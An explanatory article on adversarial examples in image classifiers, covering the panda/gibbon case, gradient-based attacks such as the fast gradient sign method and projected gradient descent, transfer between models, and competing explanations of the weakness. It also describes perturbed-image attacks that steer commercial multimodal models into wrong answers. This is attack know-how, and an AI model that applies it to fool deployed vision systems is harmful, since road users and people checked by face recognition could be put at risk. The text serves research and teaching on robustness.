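# Why adversarial examples worry AI safety researchers

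## What is an adversarial example, and why did it cause alarm?

An adversarial example is an input that someone has deliberately altered so that a machine-learning system misjudges it, although a person would still judge it correctly. In the best-known case, from 2014, researchers at Google changed the pixel values in a photograph of a panda by amounts too small to see. A neural network that had labelled the original a panda labelled the altered copy a gibbon, with much more confidence than before. Speech recognisers, spam filters and malware detectors have the same weakness, but much of the research concerns images.

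The panda example worries AI safety researchers because of what the network does with a picture and how it learned to do it.

### From pixels to a label

An image classifier, here a neural network, is a program that takes the pixel values of an image and returns a category label. A colour photograph 224 pixels wide and 224 high, a common input size, is a list of 150,528 numbers, one each for the red, green and blue of every pixel. The network multiplies these numbers by others, called weights, adds up the results, passes the sums through simple functions, and repeats the process over many layers. It then produces one score for each possible label and converts the scores into percentages that add up to 100. The classifier returns the label with the highest percentage. People usually call that percentage the classifier's confidence, although labels given with 99% confidence are not necessarily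 right 99% of the time.

The weights start out random, and training adjusts them. For each training photograph, whose correct label is known, a formula turns the classifier's output into a single number for its error, called the loss, which is small when the correct label has a high percentage and large when it has a low one. Calculus then gives the gradient, a list with one number per weight for how much the error would change if that weight changed slightly. The training program nudges every weight in the direction that lowers the error, then repeats the process with more photographs. ImageNet, the standard collection for this purpose, holds millions of images. CSET, a policy research centre at Georgetown University, points out in its introduction to the subject that a classifier trained on ImageNet is only useful if it also works on pictures from outside the collection, so researchers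 score it on a test set of images that they kept out of training.

An attacker can use the same calculus on the pixels. Mądry, Belyaeva and colleagues (2018), in *Adversarial Examples and Misclassification Attacks*, a set of MIT lecture notes, write the two procedures in almost the same form. Training holds the image *x* and its correct label *y* fixed and varies the weights, which go by the symbol θ:

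minimise over θ: error(θ, *x*, *y*)

The attacker leaves the weights alone and looks for a change to the image, δ:

maximise over δ: error(θ, *x* + δ, *y*), with δ kept small

For this, the attacker needs a gradient with one entry per pixel value instead of one per weight, which is what "the gradient" usually means in writing on attacks. Suppose the entry for the green value of some pixel is 2. Raising that value by 0.001 then raises the error by about 0.002. That increase is tiny, but the gradient has 150,528 entries, and the attacker can change all the corresponding pixel values at once. The attacker can also aim for a particular wrong answer. In an example from OpenAI's *Attacking machine learning with adversarial examples* (2017), the attacker works out which small changes to a picture of an airplane raise the probability of "cat" and makes them, and the model then labels the picture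 "cat".

The perturbation is the change added to the original input. It needs a limit, because an attacker without one could replace the airplane with a photograph of a cat, and a classifier that answered "cat" would be right. The perturbation budget, written ε (epsilon), is the largest change the attacker may make, measured by a stated rule. An attack's success rate means very little unless it is reported with the budget. The most common rule caps the change to any single pixel value. An ordinary image file stores each value as a whole number from 0 to 255, so a budget of 8/255 means that no value may change by more than 8. Another rule caps the straight-line distance between the two images (the square root of the sum of the squared changes), which lets a few pixels change a lot if the rest barely change.

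### The ostrich experiment

People were fooling classifiers well before neural networks became good at images. NIST (2025), the American standards institute, traces attacks on simple spam filters to 2004. It credits Biggio and colleagues and, separately, Szegedy, Zaremba and colleagues (2013) with discovering in 2013 that gradients make an effective general method of attack. *Intriguing properties of neural networks*, the paper by Szegedy's group, most of whom were at Google or New York University, coined the term "adversarial example" and tried the method on the deep networks that had just transformed image recognition.

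They started from an assumption that hardly anyone had thought to check. A tiny change to a picture of a dog leaves it a picture of a dog. A network that can label dogs it has never met, from new angles and in new light, ought to have no trouble with a near-copy of a photograph it already labels correctly. To test this, Szegedy and colleagues took an image *x*, picked a wrong label *l* in advance, and looked for the smallest perturbation *r* that would produce it:

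minimise ‖*r*‖₂ subject to *f*(*x* + *r*) = *l* and *x* + *r* ∈ [0, 1]ᵐ

Here *f* is the classifier and ‖*r*‖₂ is the straight-line length of the perturbation. The last condition keeps all *m* pixel values between 0 and 1, so the result is still a valid image. Nobody can solve this exactly for a deep network in reasonable time, so Szegedy and colleagues approximated the solution. They minimised a weighted sum of the perturbation's size and the classifier's error measured against the wrong label, trying different weightings until the classifier's label changed.

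For every network and image they tried, the researchers found an altered version of the image that was hard to tell from the original by eye and that the network got wrong. Their most famous demonstration used AlexNet, the network whose win in the 2012 ImageNet contest had set off the deep-learning boom. They took pictures that AlexNet labelled correctly and found a perturbation for each one that made the network label it "ostrich". Over 64 examples, the average change was about 0.0065 on a scale from 0 to 1, or less than two of the 255 steps in an ordinary image file. They chose the published examples at random.

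An experiment on handwritten digits showed that these networks were far more vulnerable to calculated perturbations than to random noise, so general fragility doesn't explain their errors. Szegedy and colleagues used MNIST, a standard set of small grey images of 784 pixels each, and measured each perturbation by its typical size per pixel (the root of the average squared change). Calculated perturbations of about 0.06 reduced accuracy to 0%, although a person could still read the digits easily. Random noise with a typical size of 1.0, the full distance from black to white and about sixteen times stronger, left accuracy at 51%, although a person could barely make out the digits.

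So the classifiers could withstand large random changes to their inputs, but not much smaller changes in particular directions. Random testing would almost never find those directions, which is one reason the weakness had gone unnoticed while test scores climbed.

A perturbation of about 0.06 also defeated a linear classifier, which only multiplies each pixel by a weight and adds up the results, so depth was not the cause either. When Szegedy and colleagues trained such a classifier with a very strong penalty on large weights, defeating it took a perturbation of 0.14, but its error on ordinary test digits rose from 7.4% to 20%.

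### Attacking a model from outside

All of this assumes a white-box attack, in which the attacker has access to the network's weights. The assumption is generous to the attacker, but it lets researchers learn how a system performs against the worst possible opponent, which is the main reason NIST gives for making it. In a black-box attack, the attacker has no such access, but can sometimes still send images to the model, see its answers, and find a perturbation by trial and error. According to NIST, recent methods of this kind often need fewer than a thousand queries.

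An attacker can also fool a model without querying it, because an adversarial example made for one model often fools another. This tendency is called transfer. Szegedy and colleagues found it in the same experiments, and it surprised them more than anything else they reported. They had expected a perturbation's exact pattern to depend on accidents of training, such as the random starting weights, and so to be useless against any other network.

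To measure how often images altered to fool one network also fool others, the researchers split the 60,000 MNIST training digits into two separate halves and trained three small networks. Networks A and B learned from the same half but had layers of different sizes. Network C had the same layout as A but learned from the other half. The researchers then perturbed test digits to fool A, without using B or C, and gave the altered digits to all three networks. The table shows the share that each network got wrong.

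| Test digits | Network A | Network B (same data, other layout) | Network C (other data, same layout) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unaltered | 2% | 2.1% | 2.1% |
| Smallest perturbation that fools A (about 0.06) | 100% | 26.2% | 5.9% |
| The same perturbation enlarged to 0.1 | 100% | 98% | 43% |
| Random noise of 0.1 | 2.6% | 2.8% | 2.7% |

The smallest perturbation has a real but slight effect on network C. When the perturbation is a little over half again as large, C misclassifies 43% of the digits, compared with less than 3% for random noise of the same strength. These networks are tiny and the images are simple, and Szegedy and colleagues noted that the attack was much weaker on a network with different training data. But A and C shared no training images and still made many of the same mistakes, which neither made on ordinary digits, so the errors are not a quirk of one training run.

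Transfer also makes secrecy a poor defence. An attacker can train their own model for the same task, use their full access to it to find perturbations, and then apply those perturbations against a system whose internals they have never seen. OpenAI describes a more careful version in which the attacker first sends chosen images to the target, records the labels it returns, and trains a substitute model to reproduce them.

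### How tiny changes add up

Szegedy and colleagues could produce adversarial examples but could only guess why they existed. They suggested that misclassified images sat in tiny pockets scattered densely through the space of possible images, like fractions along the number line, so that a pocket was always close by but a random step almost never landed in one. A year later, *Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples* (Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy, 2014) offered a much simpler explanation. Other researchers have proposed quite different causes, but this explanation requires only arithmetic and led directly to a faster attack.

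Take a linear classifier that has to choose between two labels. It multiplies each pixel value by a weight and adds everything up to get a score, and the sign of the score settles the label. Write the weights as **w**, the image as **x** and the perturbation as **η**. The score of the altered image is then

**w** · (**x** + **η**) = **w** · **x** + **w** · **η**

so the attack adds exactly **w** · **η** to the old score. With a budget of ε per pixel value, the attacker gets the most out of this by raising a value by ε wherever its weight is positive and lowering it by ε wherever its weight is negative. Every change then pushes the score the same way. If there are *n* pixel values and the average size of a weight is *m*, the score moves by ε × *m* × *n*.

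The budget limits the change to each pixel separately and does not shrink as the image gets larger, so the total effect grows with the number of pixels, *n*.

In an illustrative case, an image has 150,528 pixel values, the model's weights have an average size of 0.01, and each pixel value can change by up to 0.007. Changing one value shifts the score by at most 0.00007 on average, which is negligible. Changing every value in the direction that raises the score shifts it by 0.007 × 0.01 × 150,528, or about 10.5. Under the usual conversion from scores to probabilities, that is enough to raise a label's probability from under 1% (a score of −5) to over 99% (a score of 5.5).

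If every change keeps the same size but a coin toss decides its sign, about half the changes push the score up and half push it down, so they nearly cancel. The typical shift that remains grows only with the square root of *n*, which here is about 388, so it is around 0.007 × 0.01 × 388, or 0.03. The label that stood at under 1% stays there. Every pixel moved by the same amount in both altered images, yet the perturbation with calculated signs is nearly 400 times as effective as the random one. The digit experiment had shown the same gap between calculated and random changes. In this account, the gap comes from adding up a long list of numbers that all have the same sign, and hidden pockets aren't needed to explain it.

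A deep network is not a linear classifier, and the account would be of little interest if it stopped there. Goodfellow and colleagues argued that deep networks are close enough to linear for the same thing to happen. Engineers build them largely out of parts that behave linearly, because such networks are easier to train. If that is right, then in the neighbourhood of a given image the gradient can stand in for the weights, and an attacker can skip the slow search that produced the ostriches. The perturbation is simply

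**η** = ε × sign(∇ₓ *J*(θ, **x**, *y*))

where *J* is the classifier's error and ∇ₓ*J* is its gradient with respect to the pixels. In words: compute the gradient once, ignore how large its entries are, and move every pixel value by the full budget in whichever direction raises the error. This is the fast gradient sign method.

The cleanest test of the method used a linear classifier that told handwritten 3s from 7s, because for a linear classifier the method is exact and gives the most damaging perturbation that the budget allows. The classifier's error rate rose from 1.6% on ordinary digits to 99% on digits altered with a budget of 0.25. That budget is a quarter of the range from black to white, several times the size of the perturbations that Szegedy and colleagues had needed, and the change is visible as grey mottling. But MNIST digits are almost pure black and white, and people read the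 altered ones without difficulty. Even when shown by itself, the mottling does not look like part of a 3 or a 7.

More elaborate models did only slightly better. With the same limit on the size of the changes, a neural network of a then-current design misclassified 89.4% of the altered digits, with an average confidence of 97.6% in its wrong answers. Such high confidence undermines the obvious safeguard of having a person review cases the classifier is unsure about, because its confidence scores did not mark these cases as uncertain.

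The panda example comes from the same work. The network was GoogLeNet, a winner of the 2014 ImageNet contest, which had the correct label among its top five guesses 94% of the time, according to Codewords' *Neural networks are magical*. The perturbation budget was 0.007. Goodfellow later said in *Deep Learning Adversarial Examples* that the network's confidence in "panda" had been about 60%, and that its confidence in "gibbon" afterwards was about 99%. He added that the perturbation was so small that it vanished when he rounded the pixel values to the whole numbers of a normal image file, a detail that people who reprint the picture tend to leave out. The famous image therefore shows what happens when someone feeds unrounded numbers directly into a network. A perturbation has to be larger to survive being saved in a normal image file, let alone being photographed by a camera.

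A single step along the gradient is a crude attack, because the gradient describes the error only close to the starting image. *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks* (Mądry, Makelov and colleagues, 2017) made a stronger attack, projected gradient descent, a standard test of a model's resistance. It repeats the step many times, computing a new gradient each time, and adjusts the image whenever the total change exceeds the allowed limit to bring it back within that limit.

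The linear account also explains why adversarial examples transfer between networks. If a perturbation's direction is what matters, any perturbation pointing roughly the right way will work, and networks that learn the same task from similar pictures end up with similar directions. If wrong answers instead lay in tiny pockets, a perturbation would have to hit one network's pocket exactly, and there would be no reason to expect a second network to have a pocket in the same spot. Goodfellow and colleagues tested this by training twelve networks on MNIST from different random starts and combining their answers, in the hope that individual quirks would average out. The combined group had an error rate of 91.1% when perturbations were aimed at the whole group, and 87.9% when they were aimed at only one member.

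Goodfellow and colleagues also compared the wrong labels that different models gave. They made adversarial examples using a deep network and gave them to a simple linear classifier. When both models were wrong, they gave the same wrong label 84.6% of the time. A third model, which does not behave linearly, matched the deep network's label in only 54.3% of the cases where both were wrong. This is decent evidence for a shared linear component, but it does not show that linearity accounts for everything, as Goodfellow and colleagues acknowledged.

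### Two different worries

AlexNet and GoogLeNet are obsolete, but current systems are still vulnerable. In *One Attack to Fool Them All*, Nie, Zhang and colleagues (2026) worked out perturbations on three freely available models and gave the altered images to ten leading commercial systems that take pictures as well as text, including versions of GPT, Claude and Gemini. An attack counted as a success if an automated comparison judged that the system's description matched a different picture, which the researchers had chosen beforehand. They succeeded 77.1% of the time on average at a budget of 16/255, and 47.7% of the time at 8/255, which they tested on six of the systems. These budgets are far larger than the one used for the panda, but the task was also much harder, because the researchers couldn't see inside the systems they attacked and wanted one particular wrong answer. In *Where Can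 We Fool the Model's Mind?* (2026), three commercial models describe an altered photograph of a panda as a dog.

Adversarial examples caused alarm in 2013 and 2014 partly because of their timing. Goodfellow recalled that almost any input used to fool an object recogniser, so people were surprised when one worked. Failure on a nearly unchanged picture looked strange only once the programs had matched human scores on some tests. But the alarm itself was about two things, and the 2017 paper by Mądry and colleagues describes both in its first paragraphs.

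One worry is that these errors suggest nobody knows what an image classifier has learned. For nearly every image that a network labels correctly, there is another that looks the same to people but that the network labels wrongly. A high test score had looked like good evidence that a network had learned roughly what people mean by "panda" or "ostrich", but it shows only that the network's rule agrees with the human one on ordinary photographs. No designer chose where the two rules differ and, as CSET notes, people cannot always guess where. Goodfellow and colleagues compared such a classifier to a Potemkin village, an impressive front with nothing behind it.

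AI safety researchers see the classifier's errors as a small instance of a larger problem. In 2017, OpenAI described their hardest problem as making systems much more intelligent than people behave as their designers intended. Adversarial examples showed that simple systems, trained in the standard way on a task anyone can check, already behaved in ways nobody had intended. These errors are a problem even if no criminal exploits them, and the attacker in these experiments is mainly a means of finding them.

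The other worry is about security. Companies and governments are deploying classifiers where other people can alter what is in front of the camera, such as in cars that read road signs and face recognition systems that check identities. Kurakin, Goodfellow and Bengio (2016), in *Adversarial Examples in the Physical World*, stressed that an attacker might not need any access to the model, because adversarial examples transfer between models. OpenAI gave the example of a stop sign altered with stickers or paint so that a self-driving car would take it for a yield sign.

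This worry depends on several further assumptions. Someone has to want to carry out the attack. The alteration has to work on a real object, at different distances and in different light, not just in an image file. The machine using the camera has to act on the wrong label, with no map, second sensor or human driver to correct it. The panda example doesn't show whether any of these empirical conditions hold.

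Either worry could be justified without the other. No one has a reason to attack a program that sorts family photographs, but its errors would still be evidence about what it had learned. Engineers might one day fully understand a road-sign reader and know exactly which sticker would fool it, but a car already using it on the road could still be attacked.

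## Do researchers know why image classifiers have this weakness?

Researchers only partly know why image classifiers have this weakness. They can produce it on purpose in small networks and predict some attacks before running them, but they don't agree on what causes it in full-sized classifiers.

The linear argument explains how thousands of tiny changes can add up to a large effect, but not why a trained network is so sensitive in particular directions. It also doesn't fit some facts. Ilyas, Santurkar and colleagues pointed out in *Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Features* (2019) that adversarial examples exist where a classifier does not behave linearly, and that less linear classifiers have not turned out to be more robust.

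As the essay *Ironing Out the Squiggles* observes, the transfer of adversarial examples between models is evidence against another natural guess, that every training run leaves random bugs the way hasty programming does.

Much of the later work pursues three other ideas. Classifiers may rely on patterns that people can't see but that do predict the label. The weakness may follow from the geometry of spaces with thousands of dimensions. Or networks may store more features than they have dimensions, which researchers call superposition, so that the features interfere with one another. A good explanation should show why adversarial examples exist, why they transfer between models, and why the perturbations look like noise.

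| Explanation | Why a tiny change is enough | Why it often fools other models | Why it looks like noise |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random bugs | Each training run leaves errors near ordinary images | It should not | The errors follow no pattern |
| Non-robust features | The classifier relies on real but fragile patterns | Other models learn the same patterns from similar images | People do not notice these patterns |
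| High-dimensional geometry | Even very rare errors lie close to most images | Left open | Most directions in the space of images look like noise |
| Superposition | Small effects on many overlapping features add up | Similar data lead to similar overlaps | The attack nudges many unrelated features at once |

### Patterns that people cannot see

Ordinary training rewards a classifier for correct labels and nothing else. If some faint texture separates cats from dogs as well as their ears do, nothing in the training favours the ears. Ilyas and colleagues, who were at MIT, made this idea precise. They define a feature as any rule that turns an image into a single number, such as a score for how furry it looks. Take a classifier with two labels, *y* = +1 for cats and *y* = −1 for dogs, and scale every feature *f* so that it has an average of zero and a variance of one. A feature is ρ-useful,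 for some ρ above zero, if

average of *y* · *f*(*x*) ≥ ρ

In words, the feature tends to be positive for cats and negative for dogs. It is γ-robustly useful, for some γ above zero, if this remains true when an attacker chooses the worst perturbation δ within the budget for each image:

average of [ minimum over δ of *y* · *f*(*x* + δ) ] ≥ γ

A non-robust feature is useful but fails the second test, even with γ set to zero. Suppose a score for ear shape averages 0.8 on the first measure, and no perturbation within the budget can lower it by more than 0.1. Its average under attack is at least 0.7, so it is robust. A score for a faint texture averages 0.3, but an attacker can lower it by 0.5 in any image. Its average under attack is −0.2, so it now points to the wrong animal.

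To test the idea, Ilyas and colleagues tried to remove the non-robust features from a training set and see whether ordinary training on the rest would produce a robust classifier. They used CIFAR-10, a standard set of 32-by-32-pixel colour photographs in ten categories. They couldn't edit features directly, so they used a classifier that adversarial training had already made fairly robust. In adversarial training, a model is trained on images that are perturbed to fool it as it learns.

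The researchers ran a training photograph, say of a ship, through the robust classifier and recorded the activity of the last layer before the scores, which is the list of feature values that the classifier uses to work out its answer. They then picked another training photograph at random, say of a deer, and adjusted its pixels step by step until it produced nearly the same list. They added the result to the new "robustified" set with the label "ship". Across the new set, the patterns that the robust classifier used matched the labels, while the patterns it ignored came from the randomly chosen photographs and so had no connection with the labels. As a control, the researchers built another set in the same way from an ordinary classifier.

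They then trained new classifiers on each set by the ordinary method and tested them on the original test photographs. Clean accuracy is the share of unaltered photographs that a classifier labels correctly. Robust accuracy is the share it labels correctly after an attacker alters them within a budget, which here limits the straight-line distance between the original and altered images.

| Training method and photographs | Clean accuracy | Robust accuracy (budget 0.25) | Robust accuracy (budget 0.5) |
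|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary training, original set | 95.25% | 4.49% | 0% |
| Ordinary training, control set | 87.68% | 0.82% | 0% |
| Ordinary training, robustified set | 85.40% | 48.20% | 21.85% |
| Adversarial training, original set | 90.83% | 82.48% | 70.90% |

Changing only the photographs raised robust accuracy from under 5% to 48% at the smaller budget. Since the training method and the type of network stayed the same, they can't be the whole cause of the weakness. But the robustified set gave much less protection than adversarial training. When Crawford, Khanna and colleagues (2026), in *Adversarial Samples Are Not Created Equal*, repeated the experiment with a cap on the change to each pixel value, robust accuracy was 42.2% at a budget of 3/255 and only 2.0% at 8/255. An adversarially trained classifier reached 61.6% at 8/255.

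In their other experiment, Ilyas and colleagues tested whether a classifier could learn from non-robust features alone. They took a photograph of a dog, perturbed it slightly so that an ordinary classifier labelled it "frog", and put it in a new training set with that label. They did the same to every training photograph, using various wrong labels. To a person, the photographs look unchanged and the labels look like mistakes. The researchers trained a new classifier on this set and tested it on unaltered photographs with correct labels.

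With each wrong label chosen at random, the new classifier got 63.3% of the CIFAR-10 test photographs right, where guessing would get 10%. It got 87.9% right on a selection of ImageNet animal photographs sorted into nine groups. Classifiers trained on the original photographs got 95.3% and 96.6%.

This version has a loophole. A perturbation towards "frog" might make a photograph slightly greener, and a classifier could learn that visible hint from thousands of examples. Gabriel Goh showed in a published comment that this can happen, and Engstrom, Ilyas and colleagues (2019) accepted the point in *Discussion and Author Responses*. It was one reason they had also made a stricter version, in which the wrong label follows a fixed rule: every dog becomes a "frog", every cat a "deer", and so on. A classifier that learned from visible shapes in this set would call every real dog a frog and score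 close to zero. The classifiers trained on it scored 43.7% on CIFAR-10 and 64.4% on the ImageNet animals, so the perturbations must have contained invisible patterns that also mark out real frogs in unaltered photographs.

Eric Wallace raised a different objection in *Learning from Incorrectly Labeled Data*. The old classifier had determined which perturbation went with which label, so the new one might just be copying it. Engstrom and colleagues replied that the experiment also works when the two networks have different designs, which rules out copying the weights. The new network could still copy the old one's features, but this is already their explanation for the result.

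The explanation also predicts when adversarial examples will transfer from one network to another. If the same examples fool different networks because the networks use the same fragile patterns, a type of network that learns well from the mislabelled-looking set should also be easy to fool with examples made for the network used to create that set. Ilyas and colleagues tested five types of network and found this relationship.

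Li, Wang and colleagues (2023), in *Adversarial Examples Are Not Real Features*, doubted that such patterns should be called features. They trained networks on robust and non-robust versions of CIFAR-10 using four methods, three of which learn from pictures without labels, for instance by filling in missing patches. They checked how well a simple classifier could use what each network had learned. Every method kept at least 79% of the accuracy it reached on ordinary pictures when trained on the robust version, but one kept only 31% when trained on the non-robust version. Li and colleagues concluded that non-robust features are shortcuts that are useful for learning from labels but much less informative for other kinds of learning. That makes the patterns less general than Ilyas and colleagues had suggested, although most image classifiers learn from labels.

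### Errors that teach nothing

*Adversarial Examples are Just Bugs, Too* (Nakkiran, 2019) shows that adversarial examples don't have to use real patterns. A normal attack changes an image by repeatedly following the gradient towards the wrong label. Nakkiran added a term to each step that kept ten other classifiers, trained for the same task from different random starts, predicting the correct label. The resulting examples therefore had to exploit something peculiar to the target classifier.

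With a budget of 8/255, the normal attack fooled its target 99.6% of the time, and 52.1% of its examples also produced the chosen wrong label in a newly trained classifier. Nakkiran's attack fooled its target almost as often, 98.6% of the time, but only 0.8% of its examples transferred. He then repeated the mislabelling experiment with the fixed rule. A classifier trained on normal adversarial examples labelled 23.7% of real photographs correctly, and one trained on his labelled 2.5% correctly. The second classifier had learned the visible shapes instead, and it gave real photographs the shifted label ("frog" for a dog) 75.9% of the time.

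Nakkiran also produced the weakness in a task with no fragile patterns to learn. Each image is all black or all white, with a little noise, and 10% of the training labels are wrong. A simple rule separates black from white even if an attacker changes every pixel by almost half the range between them. Nakkiran trained a standard network on 10,000 of these images until it had memorised nearly all the labels, including the wrong ones. Pixel changes about ninety times smaller were enough to flip its answer on almost every test image. When he stopped training after one pass through the data, before the network had memorised the wrong labels, the network was robust.

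Nakkiran also objected to the definition of a non-robust feature. Adding a term that is zero on every real image but large on slightly altered ones makes any robust feature non-robust without making it less useful. Every set of images therefore has non-robust features under the definition, and finding some is no evidence about what the images are like. Ilyas and colleagues conceded that their definition allows such constructed features, but their experiment excludes them, because flipping the added term would teach a new classifier nothing about real photographs.

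Engstrom and colleagues replied that they had never meant to rule out bugs. They had claimed that fixing the bugs would not be enough, because classifiers would still use fragile patterns. They also pointed out that Nakkiran's examples no longer transferred between classifiers and were no longer useful as training data, as they would expect from their account of transfer.

Crawford and colleagues measured how common each kind of error is. For each classifier they attacked, they trained four more that differed only in their random starting weights, and compared the average output of the four before and after the perturbation. If that average barely changes, the attack has found an "adversarial bug", a flaw specific to the attacked network. If it changes as much as it would between real photographs from the two categories, the perturbation has altered features the networks share. Among successful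 attacks on an ordinary CIFAR-10 classifier, 64.3% changed the average by less than a tenth of that amount at a budget of 1/255, 39.6% at 3/255, 14.5% at 5/255 and 0.2% at 8/255. Bugs therefore explain many of the errors caused by very small perturbations, but very few at 8/255, the budget most studies use. The method assumes that separately trained networks learn much the same features. Crawford and colleagues think real cases lie on a spectrum between the two kinds.

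Still, the two weaknesses respond differently to changes in training, which is good evidence that they are distinct. Sharpness-aware minimisation, a training method that looks for weights whose error stays low even when the weights change a little, cut the share of bugs at 1/255 from 64.3% to 27.8%. But it didn't make the shared features harder to alter. With or without it, altering them took an average perturbation of 0.013 per pixel value, on a scale from 0 to 1. Adversarial training raised that figure to 0.051 and also protected against bugs.

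### The geometry of many dimensions

The experiments on features don't settle whether every classifier that makes a few mistakes must be easy to fool. Gilmer, Metz and colleagues (2018) studied this question in *The Relationship Between High-Dimensional Geometry and Adversarial Examples*, using an artificial task in which a network has to tell which of two spheres a point is on. Each point is given as a list of 500 numbers, its coordinates in 500-dimensional space. The spheres have the same centre and radii of 1 and 1.3, and half the points lie on each.

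A small network trained on 50 million points made no errors on 20 million new ones. The researchers then attacked it, moving points only along their own sphere so that the correct answer could not change. The attack found errors at an average distance of 0.18 from typical points on the inner sphere, whereas the closest two of 10,000 random points on that sphere were 1.25 apart. The attack found no errors in fewer than 100 dimensions.

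A theorem explains how errors can be so rare and yet so close. For a network with accuracy *p* on the inner sphere in *n* dimensions, the average distance to the nearest error is at most about

Φ⁻¹(*p*) / √*n*

where Φ⁻¹(*p*) is the number of standard deviations below which a share *p* of a bell curve lies (2.33 for 99%). On a sphere of radius 1, the squares of a point's 500 coordinates add up to 1, so each coordinate is typically only about 1/√500, or 0.045. Call any direction "up", and about 98% of the sphere's surface lies within 0.1 of the equator. Now suppose the network gets 1% of the surface wrong. The errors are furthest from everything else if they all sit in one cap around a pole. But there is so little surface near the pole that a cap covering 1% of it has to reach down to a height of about 0.1, and most points are near the equator, just below its edge. Any other arrangement puts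 errors even closer. By the same formula, doubling the average distance would mean cutting the error rate from one in 100 to about one in 600,000.

The theorem holds for any kind of network, and three quite different ones came close to the limit. But the theorem does not show that errors are inevitable. *A Spectral View of Adversarially Robust Features* (2018) describes a robust, nearly perfect classifier for the same spheres that needs only a modest amount of data. It uses the distances between points, which are reliably smaller on the inner sphere and barely change under a small perturbation.

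The theorem is also hard to apply to real images, which don't spread out evenly in all directions like points on a sphere. Gilmer and colleagues found that errors covering 1% of MNIST's handwritten digits could be arranged so that the average distance to the nearest error was 6.59. For a real network with an error rate of 0.7%, the average distance was 1.3. A classifier about as accurate as this network could therefore be about five times as robust, so something other than geometry must bring the errors closer.

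Salvatore, Fort and Ganguli (2026), in *Solving adversarial examples requires solving exponential misalignment*, propose that the weakness comes from the huge variety of images that a network accepts as, say, a cat. They started from random noise, followed the gradient until the network was over 90% confident of "cat", and repeated this many times. These images varied in about 3,060 of the 3,072 dimensions of a CIFAR-10 image, whereas real photographs of one category vary in only about 20. If the region that counts as "cat" nearly fills the space of images, every photograph of a dog is close to it.

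Salvatore and colleagues predicted that networks with smaller regions would be more robust, and found this pattern across 18 networks. Even the most robust of them had regions with far too many dimensions. The images start as noise, which varies in every direction, so the figure of 3,060 shows how little of the noise has to be removed before the network is confident. This describes the weakness but doesn't explain why training produces such regions.

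Measurements of real networks are also evidence against the early idea that adversarial examples occupy tiny scattered pockets. In *The geometry of neural network decision boundaries*, Paiton, Schultheiss and colleagues (2026) searched for the shortest perturbation that changed the label of each CIFAR-10 photograph, then the shortest at right angles to it, and so on for 50 directions. The distance needed to change the label grew slowly and smoothly across these directions and the ones between them, which suggests large continuous regions of error. This distance depended much more on the training method than on the network's design or test accuracy, whereas on the spheres it was limited by accuracy.

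Convolutional networks, which apply the same small filters across an image, have long been the standard design for classifiers. In *Most Convolutional Networks Suffer from Small Adversarial Perturbations* (February 2026), Daniely and Mehalel prove that one step along the gradient changes the answer of such a network with a probability of at least 95%. The step is tiny compared with the image. For an image with *d* pixel values, the step's length is the image's length divided by √*d*, times a constant, and no attack could succeed with a much smaller step.

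The idea of the proof is easiest to follow when the attacker moves continuously along the gradient. The network has two labels, and the sign of a single output number decides between them. With high probability, that number is at most some constant *a* in size, and the gradient has a length of at least another constant, *C*. Daniely and Mehalel then show that the gradient changes by at most *C*/3 anywhere within a distance of 2*a*/*C*, so its length stays above 2*C*/3. Moving that distance along it changes the output by at least

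(2*a*/*C*) × (2*C*/3) = 4*a*/3

which is more than *a*, so the sign flips. This is close to the linear argument, with a proof that the network really is nearly linear over the distance that matters.

The theorem's assumptions limit what it implies for real classifiers. The weights are random, as they are before training. The number of layers is fixed, and the layers can't widen much from one to the next. The function applied between layers has to be smooth, which excludes ReLU, a very common function that sets negative numbers to zero. Daniely and Mehalel expect that similar methods would work for ReLU. An untrained network also hasn't learned to recognize pandas, so a change in its answer isn't a mistake in the usual sense. The theorem does show that a network can be this sensitive without having learned fragile patterns from photographs. It doesn't explain why adversarial examples transfer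 between networks, since independent random networks would have unrelated gradients.

### More features than dimensions

Superposition comes from research that tries to work out what the numbers inside a network represent. Each layer holds a list of numbers, and researchers in this field often treat a feature, such as "fur" or "wheel", as a direction in the space of such lists. If feature *i* has direction **v**ᵢ, of length 1, and is present with strength *a*ᵢ, the layer's activity is the sum of all the *a*ᵢ**v**ᵢ. To read off feature *j*, later layers measure how far that activity points along **v**ⱼ:

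reading of *j* = *a*ⱼ + Σ *a*ᵢ (**v**ᵢ · **v**ⱼ), summed over every other feature *i*

If all the directions are at right angles, every product **v**ᵢ · **v**ⱼ is zero and the reading is exact. But a layer with 20 numbers has room for only 20 such directions. A network can fit 100 features by letting their directions overlap, but then the second part of the formula, the interference, is no longer zero. This usually does little harm, because most features are absent from any one picture and the network can learn to ignore weak readings.

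An attacker can make the interference add up. Suppose 1,000 other features each overlap with "fur" by 0.05, either positively or negatively. The attacker raises the strength of each positively overlapping feature by 0.02 and lowers the strength of each negatively overlapping one by the same amount. Each change adds 0.02 × 0.05, or 0.001, to the reading for fur, so together they add 1, as much as if fur were fully present. If the signs were random, the total would typically be about 0.03. The arithmetic is the same as in the linear argument, with overlapping features in place of pixels. It would also explain how the perturbations look, because the thousand features have nothing in common except their overlap with fur. The attacker can do this at each layer.

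Gorton and Lewis (2025), in *Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Superposition*, tested this on a toy model from earlier work by Elhage and colleagues. The network has to compress 100 features into 20 units and reconstruct all 100. It avoids superposition when every feature is always present, because overlaps then cause too much reconstruction error, but packs in more features when they are rare. Gorton and Lewis varied how often features appeared to produce 30 networks with different amounts of superposition.

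Vulnerability rose with superposition, except for a dip where the network arranged features in pairs pointing in opposite directions. Adversarial training in turn reduced superposition. In one pair of networks that the researchers compared closely, the ordinary one had about twice as much interference between features as the robust one. But the robust networks often resisted attacks better than expected from their amount of superposition, so the pattern of overlaps probably matters as well as the amount.

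The evidence from a real classifier is less direct. Gorton and Lewis studied versions of ResNet18, a fairly small ImageNet classifier, that other researchers had trained to different levels of robustness. Nobody knows all of the network's features, so they used sparse autoencoders, which are separate networks trained to reconstruct a layer's activity from a few patterns in a large learned set. The reconstructions were more accurate for the more robust classifiers, as expected if their features overlapped less.

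They also counted how many items on the list were active. In the last group of layers, an ordinary photograph activated 126 on average, and one altered by projected gradient descent, the repeated-step attack, activated 351. This is consistent with an attack that slightly changes many features at once. But the one-step fast gradient sign method raised the count only to 128.

Gorton and Lewis admit they have no way to vary superposition directly in a real model, so they can't test whether reducing it makes a classifier more robust. They can only make a classifier more robust and observe that superposition seems to fall. They suspect that superposition may be the main cause of adversarial examples, but say their experiments establish only that it is probably one of the causes.

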